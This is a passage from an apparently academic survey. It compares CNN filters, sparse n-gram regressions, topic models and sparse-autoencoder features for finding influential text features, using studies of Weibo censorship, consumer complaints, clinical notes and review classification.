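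Many of the 3-grams seem to come from a single news story. In early 2020, research institutes in Shanghai and Wuhan announced that Shuanghuanglian, a herbal liquid, could suppress the new coronavirus. The regression selected "Can suppress / new / coronavirus", "Do / a lot / of experiments", "Chinese Academy of Sciences / Shanghai / Drug" and "Chinese Academy of Sciences / Wuhan / Virus", which all fit reports of the announcement. The Chinese abbreviation for the Wuhan institute, 武汉病毒所, begins with 武汉病毒, "Wuhan virus". If the blacklist matches character strings, it catches every post that uses this abbreviation, including reports about the herbal liquid.

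"Do a lot of experiments" has the largest coefficient of any selected 3-gram, at 0.09, but it probably has no effect on censorship. It appears alongside the keyword, like the politician's title in the earlier example. The CNN's filters responded to the institute's name, which contains the cause of the censorship.

The topic model did even worse. Ayers and colleagues labelled 11 of its 16 topics as being about traditional Chinese medicine, with keywords such as "Shuanghuanglian", "Shanghai" and "can be suppressed". Three more, all labelled "public accountability", have the same ten keywords in different orders, yet their coefficients are 0.23, −0.14 and −0.15. Another topic has a coefficient of −1.21, which, taken literally, would mean an impossible drop of 121 percentage points in the probability of censorship. Regressions can produce such coefficients when features overlap heavily or hardly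 vary.

These topics also show how features that occur together can mislead an experimenter. Fong and Grimmer originally argued that randomly assigning texts to readers is enough to identify the effects of topics, provided that the topics capture everything in the text that matters. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, they later emphasised that randomisation alone is insufficient, because an unmeasured feature can accompany a measured one. Even if people were shown random Weibo posts, the herbal liquid and the institute's name would still appear together. Ayers and colleagues therefore recommend using their filters mainly to suggest phrases for a controlled experiment.

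The CNN's features also predicted censorship better than either benchmark's, with a higher adjusted R² and a lower error on held-out posts.

### An n-gram model that reproduces the blacklist

A blacklist is an unusual outcome because an n-gram model can reproduce it almost perfectly. Let xⱼ be 1 if a post contains keyword j and 0 otherwise, and set

z = −5 + 10(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ)

The regression gives a post with no keyword a probability of 0.007 and a post with one or more keywords at least 0.993. It makes no errors on a list of simple keywords, whereas the CNN misclassified 13% of posts.

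The real list is slightly harder, because at least one entry, "inaction & local government", requires two expressions in the same post. A regression can handle one such pair by giving each half a weight that is too small to flag a post by itself. With two pairs, it also flags some wrong combinations. Suppose the list contains A with B and C with D, and the regression flags a post when its weights add up to at least t. The weights of A and B must add up to at least t, and so must those of C and D, so all four add up to at least 2t. Then either A and C or B and D must also add up to at least t, and the regression wrongly flags posts that contain only that combination. The CNN's last layer has the same limitation, which the CNN can avoid only if both halves of a pair fit in one window or if BERT's vectors carry information about one half to the other. In an n-gram model, the analyst can fix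 the problem by adding a feature for each pair.

The baseline performed much worse than this ideal regression, and its settings explain a good deal of the gap. The selected 3-grams show how the software divided the text into words. "Wuhan" and "Virus" are separate words, so "Wuhan virus" is a 2-gram, while "Jiang Chaoliang" is a single word. The provincial party committee and "Secretary" are one word each. At least three of the five phrases that the CNN recovered are therefore too short to be 3-grams, and the regression could find them only inside longer strings. A post that mentions Jiang Chaoliang without his full title doesn't contain the selected 3-gram. A CNN filter avoids this problem because it can give almost no weight to the characters around a name.

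The selected 3-grams don't show how the software divided the other two phrases. If those are also shorter than three words, the baseline could not represent any of the five directly. The minimum of 200 occurrences could have excluded Shincheonji Church too, because a longer string containing the name is rarer than the name.

The limit of 16 features probably matters less, since 16 well-chosen keywords could cover the most common reasons for censorship. Here, several of the features were fragments of one news story, and only twelve 3-grams remained after Ayers and colleagues removed perfect duplicates. Allowing shorter n-grams would also reduce this repetition, because "Wuhan virus" would account for most of what those fragments predict.

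A direct test would give the regression the same Chinese characters as the CNN. The candidate features would be all strings of two to seven characters that occur in at least five posts, each recorded as present or absent. The analyst would fit the regression twice, once with at most 16 features and once with a cross-validated penalty. It would very likely recover all five phrases and score at least as high as the CNN.

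That result would reflect this dataset more than CNNs in general. N-grams have the greatest advantage when a keyword list determines the outcome. Ayers and colleagues expect their method to do especially well when people can express the same idea in many interchangeable ways, but handling that variety doesn't help much when censorship follows a blacklist. The Weibo posts are useful for checking whether a method finds known causes, but poorly suited to showing that filters can do something n-grams can't.

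Anyone who has the blacklist can also delete 武汉病毒 from a post, work out whether the edited post would still be censored, and check whether each model's prediction changes accordingly. This test would be impossible with real censors. A model that relies on "do a lot of experiments" would still predict censorship for a post that had become acceptable.

### What the filters found in the complaints

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) had already applied the topic model to 113,424 complaints from the same bureau and hand-labelled eight topics. Detailed complaints and complaints about loan payments were more likely to get a prompt response, and complaints about debt collectors were less likely to. The paper warns that the texts were not randomly assigned, so people who write about certain subjects may also differ in ways that affect how companies treat them.

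On Ayers and colleagues' sample, the CNN's accuracy of 0.76 was barely better than calling every response timely. Its F1 of 0.33 must be for late responses, since calling every response timely would give an F1 of 0.86 for timely ones. If a quarter of the test complaints had late responses, the two scores imply that the CNN found only about a quarter of them, and that a little over half of the complaints it flagged had late responses.

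The three methods agree fairly well on broad subjects:

| Subject | CNN filter labels | Selected 3-grams | Topic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | debt collection attempts; debt dispute | debt collection agency; attempt collect debt; fair debt collection | debt collection (legal); debt collection (logistical); debt validation |
| Credit records | credit disputes | credit reporting agencies; information credit report | credit reporting; credit report dispute |
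| Phone calls | reference to phone calls/voicemails | phone number xxxx; call xxxx xxxx | bank communication; customer service |
| Banks and cards | banking processes | credit card account; bank xxxx xxxx | credit card services; payment processing |
| Payday loans | payday loans | none | none |
| Grammar | disputed action/infinitive verb; use of contractions | none | none |
| Mortgages | none | none | home financing; mortgage documentation |

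Only the CNN has features for payday loans and grammar, but it has no filter labelled for mortgages, while the topic model has several mortgage topics. All three methods associate debt collection with late responses, as the 2018 paper did. Some of these features may mainly indicate what kind of company the complaint is about.

The labels that make the CNN look most distinctive have weak statistical support. Only three of its 12 active filters have bootstrap intervals that exclude zero:

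| Filter label | Coefficient | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| banking processes | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.43 |
| disputed action/infinitive verb | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| reference to phone calls/voicemails | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| payday loans | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.01 |
| use of contractions | −0.09 | −0.20 to 0.02 |

The "payday loans" filter has the largest output weight in the CNN, at −0.94, and its top phrases are the easiest to read. But its effect on the outcome is uncertain once the regression controls for the other filters.

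The filter labeled "Banking processes" has the strongest association with timely responses, but its label may be wrong. Four of its five top phrases contain "our" or "we": "direct deposit our accounts are", "have used our bank", "jersey ( we pre" and "when processing our new mortgage". The filter may therefore respond to people who write as a couple, a family or a business. This is a guess from five phrases, but the analyst can easily check it by counting "we" and "our" in held-out complaints and seeing whether they predict the filter's activation better than words about banking do.

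If the guess is right, two of the three filters with clear effects depend on words that were missing from the baseline's input. Standard stop-word lists include "we", "our" and "to", and "to" begins four of the top five phrases for the infinitive filter. The contractions filter is similarly affected, but "n't" survived the removal of stop words and is the first keyword of a topic that the topic model's results list as "employment issues". So the topic model lacks a grammatical feature partly because of how this topic was labelled.

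Payday loans are probably missing from the baseline because "payday loan" is only a 2-gram. The CNN's top phrases print "payday" as "pay day", probably because BERT splits the word into pieces, as it does when it turns "derogatory" into "der oga tory". The baseline could include "payday loan" only as part of longer strings such as "payday loan company", each of which would have to occur 50 times to qualify.

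At least four of the 12 active filters therefore seem to respond to patterns that the baseline's settings excluded. A regression on 1- to 3-grams that kept stop words could represent most of these patterns. It is less certain than on Weibo that the regression would select them, because no blacklist guarantees that a few short phrases determine the outcome.

On held-out complaints, the three feature sets had about the same error, and the CNN had only a modest advantage in adjusted R², so there is little reason to expect a large difference. None of them predicts late responses well, so some of the features that differ between them may be noise.

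### The four correlation matrices

The study's appendix includes four feature correlation matrices, one for each pairing of dataset and benchmark. The rows are either topics or selected 3-grams. Ayers and colleagues plot the matrices to show which patterns each method detects or misses, but they don't report the exact correlations.

The feature lists give some reason for caution in reading the plots. On Weibo, there are several filters for the virology institute and several 3-grams from the story about the herbal liquid, so any block of high correlations between them would be one match counted many times. The frequencies also limit the correlations. A 3-gram that appears in 200 of the 28,386 posts can have a correlation of at most 0.25 with a filter that fires in a tenth of the posts, even if the filter fires every time the 3-gram appears.

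In the complaints matrix, half of the 3-grams contain the "xxxx" mark. Long, detailed complaints tend to have more of these marks, so a correlation between a filter and "phone number xxxx" could come from document length alone.

Ayers and colleagues scored each feature set separately, so the prediction scores don't show how much the sets overlap. The joint regression described earlier would show this, and it would need only the features the study already computed.

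### Human readers, stability and later work

The claim about variety is weaker because it rests on labels that nobody tested on independent readers. Nobody measured stability across training runs either, so a filter such as "use of contractions" could be an accident of one run. Ayers and colleagues leave both gaps to future work.

The Weibo data would make the human evaluation unusually objective. Readers could try to guess the blacklisted keywords from one method's top phrases, without knowing which method produced them. The score would be the number of correct guesses, so nobody would have to judge whether a label sounds convincing.

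Later research on finding influential text features has largely used features from language models and has not repeated this comparison. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) start from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They keep between 16 and 256 features that differ most between two classes of text, fit an L1-penalised logistic regression for each number of features, and rank each feature by its median position across the fits. This ranking favours features that stay important when the set of other features changes. It doesn't measure stability across training runs, because the autoencoder stays the same.

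Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, comes closer to providing the missing evaluation of labels. Carlson has a language model describe each feature from texts in which the feature is strongly present, then measures the description's quality with a classification task on held-out texts. The descriptions are written anew for each dataset because ready-made ones are usually poor on texts unlike the autoencoder's training data. The method also limits false discoveries when an analyst tests thousands of features at once. Ayers and colleagues reduced this risk by learning only 16 features.

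The experiment that should follow discovery is difficult because changing one feature of a text tends to change related ones too. Feldman and colleagues found this when they used a language model to write texts in which one feature was stronger or weaker. Someone who rewrote complaints to sound less like payday-loan disputes, for example, might also make them more polite or less detailed. They therefore adjust for the rest of the text, using a numerical summary of it. But a good summary can also be used to identify which version a reader saw, so adjusting for the full summary leaves no comparable texts with and without the feature. They remove the information about the feature from the summary first, and in simulations this gave consistently better estimates than adjusting for the full summary.

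## Comparisons on newsgroups, hospital notes and reviews

Several older studies compared neural text classifiers with linear ones on collections other than the Weibo posts and consumer complaints. The main ones date from 2016 to 2019, before transformers replaced CNNs and recurrent networks as the standard tools for most purposes. The studies compared the words or short passages that each model relied on, but none matched individual filters with n-grams. In two of them, doctors rated the results.

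### Newsgroup posts

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, trained four classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups on subjects such as space, medicine and computer graphics. They used 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 from a different period for testing. Three classifiers were CNNs with static embeddings, 600 to 800 filters, and windows of one, two or three words. The fourth was a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the TF-IDF scores of 70,631 single words, including stop words. The SVM was 80.10% accurate, and the CNNs were 79.79%, 80.19% and 79.75% accurate, from the narrowest window to the widest.

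To find out which words mattered, Arras and colleagues divided each model's score for a group among the words of the post. In the SVM, a word's share is its weight times its TF-IDF score, plus a small part of the bias. For the CNNs they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score. Each filter's contribution, v × h, goes to the window that produced the maximum, and the words in that window divide it in proportion to their slot scores. Apart from small terms for the biases, this simplifies to

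relevance of a word = Σ v × (the word's slot score)

where the sum runs over the active filters whose winning window contains the word. Relevance is therefore a weight times a value in both models, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

The CNN and the SVM produced quite different lists of the 30 most relevant words for each group. The two-word CNN's list for the space group starts with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". The SVM's list includes the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho", in 7th, 13th and 20th place. These names do predict the group. Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% were in the space group, and all nine training posts containing "nicho" came from that group. In the SVM's list for medicine, "she" came 20th because one test post used it 18 times. The CNN also gave relevance to words that never occurred in the training posts, such as "weightlessness",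 which the SVM could not use.

Part of this contrast comes from how Arras and colleagues made the lists. The SVM's relevance combines all occurrences of a word in a post, while the CNN's is calculated separately for each position, so only the SVM's list could include a word because it was repeated. Ranking words by their average relevance across posts would probably have removed "she". The names are a more interesting difference, but a CNN in the FIND experiments also learned names from newsgroup posts.

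### The explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues also proposed a score for how explainable a model is, the explanatory power index:

1. Combine the words of each test post into one summary vector, weighting them by their relevance to the group that the model predicted.
2. Classify half of the posts by a vote among the most similar posts in the other half.
3. Repeat with ten random splits and report the best average accuracy over different numbers of voters.

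The CNN's summary vectors are sums of weighted word embeddings, while the SVM's have one position per word. The CNN's weights can be a single relevance for each word or a separate relevance for each number in the word's embedding.

| Relevance used for weighting | CNN, 1 word | CNN, 2 words | CNN, 3 words | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each number in the vector | 0.8045 | 0.8076 | 0.8034 | – |
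| One per word | 0.7792 | 0.7847 | 0.7793 | 0.7978 |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the CNN is easier for people to understand, but the evidence is weak. Its lead was one percentage point, significant only at the 10% level, and it scores lower than the SVM when each word gets a single relevance value. No person judged any of the explanations. The summary vectors depend on the predicted group, so posts may be close together mainly because the model made the same prediction for them. The index would then be close to the model's accuracy, which fits the best values of about 0.80 for all four models.

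The index does help determine whether the CNN's different word list comes from convolution or from pretrained embeddings. A CNN with one-word windows can't detect phrases, yet it nearly equalled the two-word CNN in accuracy and the index. Wider windows therefore added little on this task, and the embeddings are the likelier explanation. They account directly for the unseen words. They may also account for the missing names. A name without a pretrained vector gets a vector of zeros, and common first names tend to have similar vectors, so it is hard for a filter to pick out one.

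Embeddings alone were not enough, though. With equal word weights, summary vectors made from embeddings scored 0.62, below the 0.67 for vectors with one position per word. There is also some evidence that the wider filters used phrases, since deleting the most relevant words from correctly classified posts hurt the two- and three-word CNNs more than the one-word CNN. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings would have separated the two explanations better, but Arras and colleagues didn't include one.

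### Ten conditions in hospital notes

The linear models did far worse on hospital notes. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, used 1,610 discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay in hospital. At least two annotators checked each summary for ten conditions. The CNN used embeddings pretrained on all the discharge summaries in the same database. The study compared it with logistic regressions on single words and on n-grams of up to five words, and with models built on cTAKES, software that recognises medical concepts in text. In one cTAKES model, clinicians chose which concepts to keep.

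The scores below are F1, multiplied by 100.

| Condition | Notes with it | CNN | Single words | n-grams | Chosen concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer | 161 | 74 | 56 | 47 | 67 |
| Advanced heart disease | 275 | 75 | 44 | 55 | 65 |
| Advanced lung disease | 167 | 62 | 24 | 32 | 39 |
| Chronic neurological disease | 368 | 69 | 46 | 51 | 70 |
| Chronic pain | 321 | 57 | 41 | 44 | 56 |
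| Alcohol abuse | 196 | 81 | 67 | 59 | 82 |
| Substance abuse | 155 | 83 | 56 | 48 | 75 |
| Obesity | 126 | 97 | 30 | 28 | 68 |
| Psychiatric disorders | 295 | 83 | 50 | 45 | 72 |
| Depression | 460 | 84 | 58 | 60 | 78 |

The CNN beat the n-gram regression on all ten conditions, by 13 to 69 points. The gap on obesity is large enough to raise doubts about the baseline. The precision and recall figures are consistent with a test set containing 20 obese patients' notes, of which the CNN found 19 with no false alarms and the n-gram model found four with five false alarms. Doctors usually name obesity outright, so n-grams should work well for it, and the concept model's score of 68 shows that much of the information was easy to extract. The regression probably had far too many n-grams to choose from, given only about 1,130 training notes, around 90 of them positive. A stronger regularization penalty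 might have closed much of the gap.

In a second study, a logistic regression matched a CNN's overall scores after hand-written rules had removed the irrelevant text. Yao, Mao and Luo (2019), in *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, worked on a public challenge covering obesity and 15 related diseases. The rules picked out the names of the diseases and their synonyms, and both the logistic regression and the CNN, which used word embeddings, received only those phrases. Where the task was to judge a patient's condition from indirect evidence, both had an overall macro-F1 of 0.68, and both scored 0.97 for obesity. Where the notes had to mention the disease explicitly, both scored 0.80 overall. The study doesn't repeat the test by Gehrmann and colleagues, because its notes and labels are different, and its CNN could not find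 phrases that the rules had missed.

Phrase length mattered more here than on the newsgroups. Gehrmann and colleagues found that windows wider than one word significantly improved the CNN, while longer n-grams made no significant difference to the regression. The definition of advanced heart disease may explain this difference. It includes an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 30% or less, and the CNN's top phrases include "cardiomyopathy, EF 15" and "EF 20 30". Each exact string is rare, but one filter can respond to all of them if the numbers have similar vectors.

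Gehrmann and colleagues also tried the control that the newsgroup study lacked, a logistic regression on the average of a note's word embeddings. It did no better than chance on any of the ten conditions. They attribute this to the averaging, because a few informative words hardly affect the average embedding of a note that can exceed 4,000 words. That may be right, but a problem in training could also explain why the model failed on all ten.

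Clinicians then rated the five most important features for each condition, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator). The CNN's phrases averaged 2.44 and the chosen concepts 1.9. The clinicians didn't rate the n-gram model's phrases, so the ratings can't show whether a CNN's phrases are better than n-grams. The two lists also came from different measures. The importance score for concepts ignores direction, so a concept can rank highly because it counts against the condition. For alcohol abuse, the score picked out concepts such as "Sodium" and "Pain". The clinicians weren't told which model each item came from, but they may have been able to guess, because "Heart" and "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis" don't look like the output of one system. They had also annotated the notes, which helps them judge relevance but means they already had the study's definitions in mind.

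### Passages that explain a medical code

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, had a doctor compare explanations from neural models with those from a logistic regression. The task was to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries from the same database, with 8,922 possible codes and 47,724 training summaries. Their model, CAML, is a CNN that replaces max pooling with attention. For each code, it gives every window in the document an attention weight and takes the weighted average of the windows. They compared it with an ordinary max-pooling CNN and a logistic regression on single words.

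For 100 predicted codes, each method selected its most important four-word window, which was shown with five words of context on either side. A fourth method picked the window most similar to the code's official description, without using a trained model. A physician marked every passage that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, later tried to reproduce these scores. The stored ratings no longer recorded which method had produced which passage, so they retrained or rebuilt the models and assigned each passage to the method that ranked it highest. This recovered 99 of the 100 cases. F1 in the table is calculated over all document-code pairs.

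| Method | F1 for predicting codes | Informative | Highly informative | Informative, after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 0.539 | 46 | 22 | 54 |
| Code description | – | 48 | 20 | 48 |
| Logistic regression | 0.272 | 41 | 18 | 43 |
| Max-pooling CNN | 0.419 | 36 | 13 | 46 |

In the original results, the ordinary CNN predicted codes much better than the regression, but its explanations were rated slightly worse. With the reassigned ratings, the CNN's explanations rank higher. With 100 cases and one physician, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so neither ranking of the explanations is reliable.

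The way Mullenbach and colleagues extracted the CNN's passages may have put it at a disadvantage. They scored each window by adding up the output weights of the filters whose maximum fell there, without using the activations, so a filter that barely fired counted as much as one that fired strongly. The CNN had 500 filters, and many of their maxima were probably what Jacovi and colleagues call accidental. Multiplying each output weight by the filter's pooled activation would have been a fairer test.

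The score of 48 for the code descriptions matters more than the order of the models. Those passages had nothing to do with how any model made its prediction, yet the physician found them as informative as CAML's. The ratings therefore measure whether a passage would persuade a doctor, not whether it is faithful to the model. (The comparison also favoured this method a little, because it excluded cases where no window shared a word with the description.)

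Wood-Doughty and colleagues also trained L1-penalised linear models on single words to imitate DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the codes' descriptions. They scored the imitations on the true codes with AUC, the chance that a document with a code ranks above one without it. Averaged over codes, the AUC was 0.901 for the imitations, 0.906 for DR-CAML and 0.596 for a logistic regression trained on the true codes. Single words can therefore support much better rankings than the ordinary regression learned, at least for rare codes with few training examples. But of the eight codes ranked highest for each document, 48% were correct for the imitations, 55% for the ordinary regression and 70% for DR-CAML.

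More recent work replaces a physician's votes with passages that annotators have marked as evidence for each code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) compares the output of explainable coding systems with such passages. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) tests CAML and two later neural models on a new dataset with more annotations per code. Marked passages make the comparison repeatable. They could also be used to score an n-gram regression, which was not among the three models tested.

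### Overlap of top words

Reading two lists side by side, as Arras and colleagues did, leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. A simple alternative is to count the words that the lists share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

J = (words in both lists) / (words in either list)

Two ten-word lists that share five words have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33, so a moderate value can mean that half of each list matches.

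In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the words in each document that mattered most to a linear SVM, XGBoost (a model made of many small decision trees), BERT and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). None of these is a CNN. The tasks were to classify 12,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative, to do the same for single sentences from film reviews, and to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They identified the important words first with the models' built-in measures, such as the SVM's weights and the neural models' attention, and then with general methods such as LIME, which removes random words from a text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small linear model to those changes.

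They print the top ten words for one restaurant review, and the overlaps can be counted from those lists:

| Pair of models | Shared, built-in measures | Jaccard | Shared, LIME | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 0.43 | 7 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.33 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 |
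| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.25 |

This one review fits the overall results. Lai and colleagues found that the SVM and XGBoost shared more top words with each other than with the neural models, whichever method they used. LIME generally increased the overlap between models, so some of the mismatch under the built-in measures comes from comparing weights with attention.

The researchers had expected models to share more words when they predicted the same label. This was generally true for the film-review sentences, but not for the fake hotel reviews with any method or for Yelp with LIME.

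Overlap also fell as documents got longer, and chance explains some of the drop. If two models each pick five words at random from a sentence of 20 different words, they share 1.25 on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.14. If they each pick ten from a review of 100 different words, the similarity is about 0.05. Lai and colleagues plot a random baseline for this reason. For the top one or two words in film-review sentences, XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random lists would.

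Jaccard similarity can understate the agreement between filters and n-grams, because it counts "awful" and "terrible" as a complete mismatch, as it does "pay day loan" and "day loan company". A filter that responds to twenty phrasings of a complaint about a late reply could share no exact phrase with a regression that selected a different phrasing. Grouping near-synonyms and overlapping phrases before counting would reduce this problem. As with correlations, the overlap between two CNNs trained from different seeds is a useful baseline.

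*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026), a much larger study, found similar disagreement outside text. It made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 tabular datasets using SHAP, which credits each feature with its average effect on the prediction when it joins different combinations of the others. Even when two models predicted the same class, their feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Rankings agreed much more between models of the same type than between, say, a tree-based model and a linear one. SHAP values depend only on how predictions vary with inputs, so two models that gave identical probabilities for every possible input would have identical SHAP values. The disagreement arises because models can choose the same class for the cases in a dataset and still respond differently when the inputs change.

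### The pattern and its exceptions

Linear and neural models usually relied on different words in these studies, even when they were equally accurate. The difference in accuracy depended heavily on the data. Topic words and thousands of posts were enough for the SVM to do well on newsgroups, but the n-gram regression performed poorly on long hospital notes with few positive examples.

There are exceptions. For a code meaning an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, CAML and the logistic regression picked exactly the same passage, about a "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm". On an older version of the hospital database, Mullenbach and colleagues' regression ranked codes better than their max-pooling CNN. Of the regression's top eight codes, 42.5% were correct, against 38.8% for the CNN.

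These studies provide limited evidence about phrases. Arras and colleagues, Mullenbach and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues gave their linear models only single words. A phrase that only the CNN found may therefore have been unavailable to the linear model, as with several filters in the complaints study. Gehrmann and colleagues used longer n-grams, but nobody rated them. The two hospital studies also used the same intensive-care records, so they are not independent tests.

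Recent studies mostly use linear models as accuracy benchmarks. *Baszta*, the Polish safety classifier, takes its n-gram model's high score as a sign that the task depends largely on vocabulary. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, compared a CNN with logistic regression on 42,000 Chinese descriptions of medical devices. The CNN was more accurate. They describe the regression as clearly interpretable, but its inputs were the 768 numbers that BERT produces for each description, so its weights don't correspond to words or phrases.

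## The same comparison with features taken from language models

Large language models now do much of the text classification that CNNs once did, and their internal numbers are no more readable than the BERT inputs in the medical-device study. We can still ask whether these models' features match readable phrases, but we have to extract the features first. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero.

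### How a sparse autoencoder works

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the version of the SAE that many recent studies use:

1. Take the list of D activations for a token, a.
2. Multiply it by learned weights and add learned biases to get M new numbers, one per feature: W₁(a − b₀) + b₁.
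3. Keep the K largest of these numbers and set all the others to zero, along with any negative ones. The result is z.
4. Rebuild the activations from the few features that are left: â = W₂z + b₂.
5. Adjust all the weights and biases to make the squared difference between a and â as small as possible.

M can be larger than D, but K is far smaller than M. An older version has no limit of K features and instead adds an L1 penalty on z to the loss. That penalty limits how many features are active in any one text, whereas the L1 penalty in the sparse n-gram model limits how many n-grams the whole model uses.

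In steps 2 and 3, each feature has its own weights and bias, and negative values become zero, so it works much like a CNN filter one token wide applied to contextual vectors. The main difference is that training a CNN favors filters that help predict the outcome, while training an SAE favors features that help rebuild the activations, whether or not they predict anything.

Peng and colleagues list features from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, including one for the national debt or debt ceiling, one for North Dakota, and one for phrases that emphasise negation or absence. The first two have obvious n-gram counterparts, but the third would need a long list of phrases.

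### What carries over from the CNN

Most steps of the comparison survive, with some changes.

| Step | CNN filters | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Get one value per document | Highest activation of any window | Highest activation of any token, the last token's activation, or one value for the whole text |
| Read the top phrases | Short windows | Tokens in context, or whole texts |
| Write labels | A person can label all 16 | A language model labels them |
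| Select with an L1 penalty | Removes a few weak filters | Picks a few features out of thousands |
| Correlate with n-grams | A matrix with 16 columns | A matrix with thousands of columns |

The correlations depend on how each feature is reduced to one value per document. Carlson pools each feature over a text and records only whether the result is above zero, which gives about 10,000 yes-or-no indicators. The earlier formula for the highest possible correlation between two yes-or-no features then applies exactly.

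Thousands of columns also make chance matches more likely. With 1,000 documents, the best of 5,000 unrelated n-grams had a correlation of about 0.12 with a single filter. In a matrix of 5,000 n-grams and 10,000 features, the largest chance correlation would be around 0.18, or much higher if many features are rare. The shuffling test still works, but each shuffle requires a new search of the whole matrix.

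Selecting features with an L1 penalty is now essential. Movva, Peng and colleagues described a complete procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They train an SAE on 1,536-dimensional embeddings of whole texts and fit an L1-penalised regression of the outcome on the SAE's features. They then search for the penalty that leaves exactly the number of features they want, much as Ayers and colleagues limited their 3-grams to 16. A language model writes several labels for each selected feature, and they keep the label that best separates texts with high activations from texts with low ones.

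Feldman and colleagues rank features by median position, which is meant to offset the instability of L1 selection. They applied this ranking to comments from Californian council meetings (civil or uncivil), political advertisements (Republican or Democratic) and Reddit comments (hostile to or supportive of an out-group). The highest-ranked features included both specific linguistic markers and broad topics, a mix similar to that of the complaints filters.

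The SAE is trained without the outcome, so an analyst can use the same features for many outcomes without retraining it. But SAE features have no output weights like those that show what each CNN filter adds to the prediction. The weights in a regression on SAE features describe only that regression. The language model itself may rely on entirely different features when prompted to classify the text.

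Finding out which features a model uses requires intervening inside it, for example by switching off a filter. Feldman and colleagues raised one feature at a time while a language model generated text, then measured how strongly the feature appeared in that text. As they raised a feature, its presence in the text sometimes grew steadily, sometimes stayed flat and then jumped, and sometimes hardly changed. In all three models they tested, features from middle layers combined a steady response with coherent text better than features from early or late layers. Because these tests measured effects on generated text, they don't show which features a model uses to classify a text.

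### How much a label can lose

Movva and colleagues also proved a result that applies to CNN filters as much as to SAE features. For any yes-or-no property of a text, let S be the absolute difference in average outcome between texts that have the property and texts that don't. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ [1 − min(precision, recall)] / min(share of texts without the label, share without the feature)

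Here precision is how often the feature fires when the label fits, and recall is how often the label fits when the feature fires.

The invented "payday loans" rule from earlier matched 60 of 1,000 complaints. Its filter was active in 90, and 45 complaints were in both groups. Precision is 0.75 and recall 0.50, so the bound is 0.50 / 0.91 = 0.55. If late responses were 30 percentage points more common when the filter was active, the difference for complaints that fit the label could be anything from zero to 85 points. With precision and recall of 0.95, the bound would be about 0.05, and the label would be nearly as predictive as the filter. Researchers can therefore check whether a label is accurate enough before testing it in an experiment.

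### Detecting a concept somebody has already named

Two large studies from 2025 found that SAE features did no better than simple methods at classifying text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. They took the last token's activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, and ran them through public SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features. They then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes, and compared it with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression.

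To avoid picking a winner after seeing the test results, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation data for each task, then recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with the SAE method among the candidates and once without it. With up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE method had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including it also brought no meaningful improvement with few training examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the SAE method did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

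One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks is to tell whether an English sentence contains "living room", which amounts to detecting a 2-gram. A regression on n-grams would solve it perfectly but presumably fail on sentences in another language. The SAE classifier used eight features, and a language model's labels for them ranged from mentions of living rooms to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature whose label best fitted the task raised the AUC on sentences in a different language by 0.024. The same pruning raised the AUC by 0.052 on a second task, but the researchers concluded that a third task needed all eight features.

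In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison with word counts. They took 500 concepts from existing labels of SAE features and had a language model write texts expressing each one. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The word-count method was a regularised logistic regression on single words only. The scores are AUCs, averaged over two layers in each of two models.

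| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the classes' average activations | 0.942 |
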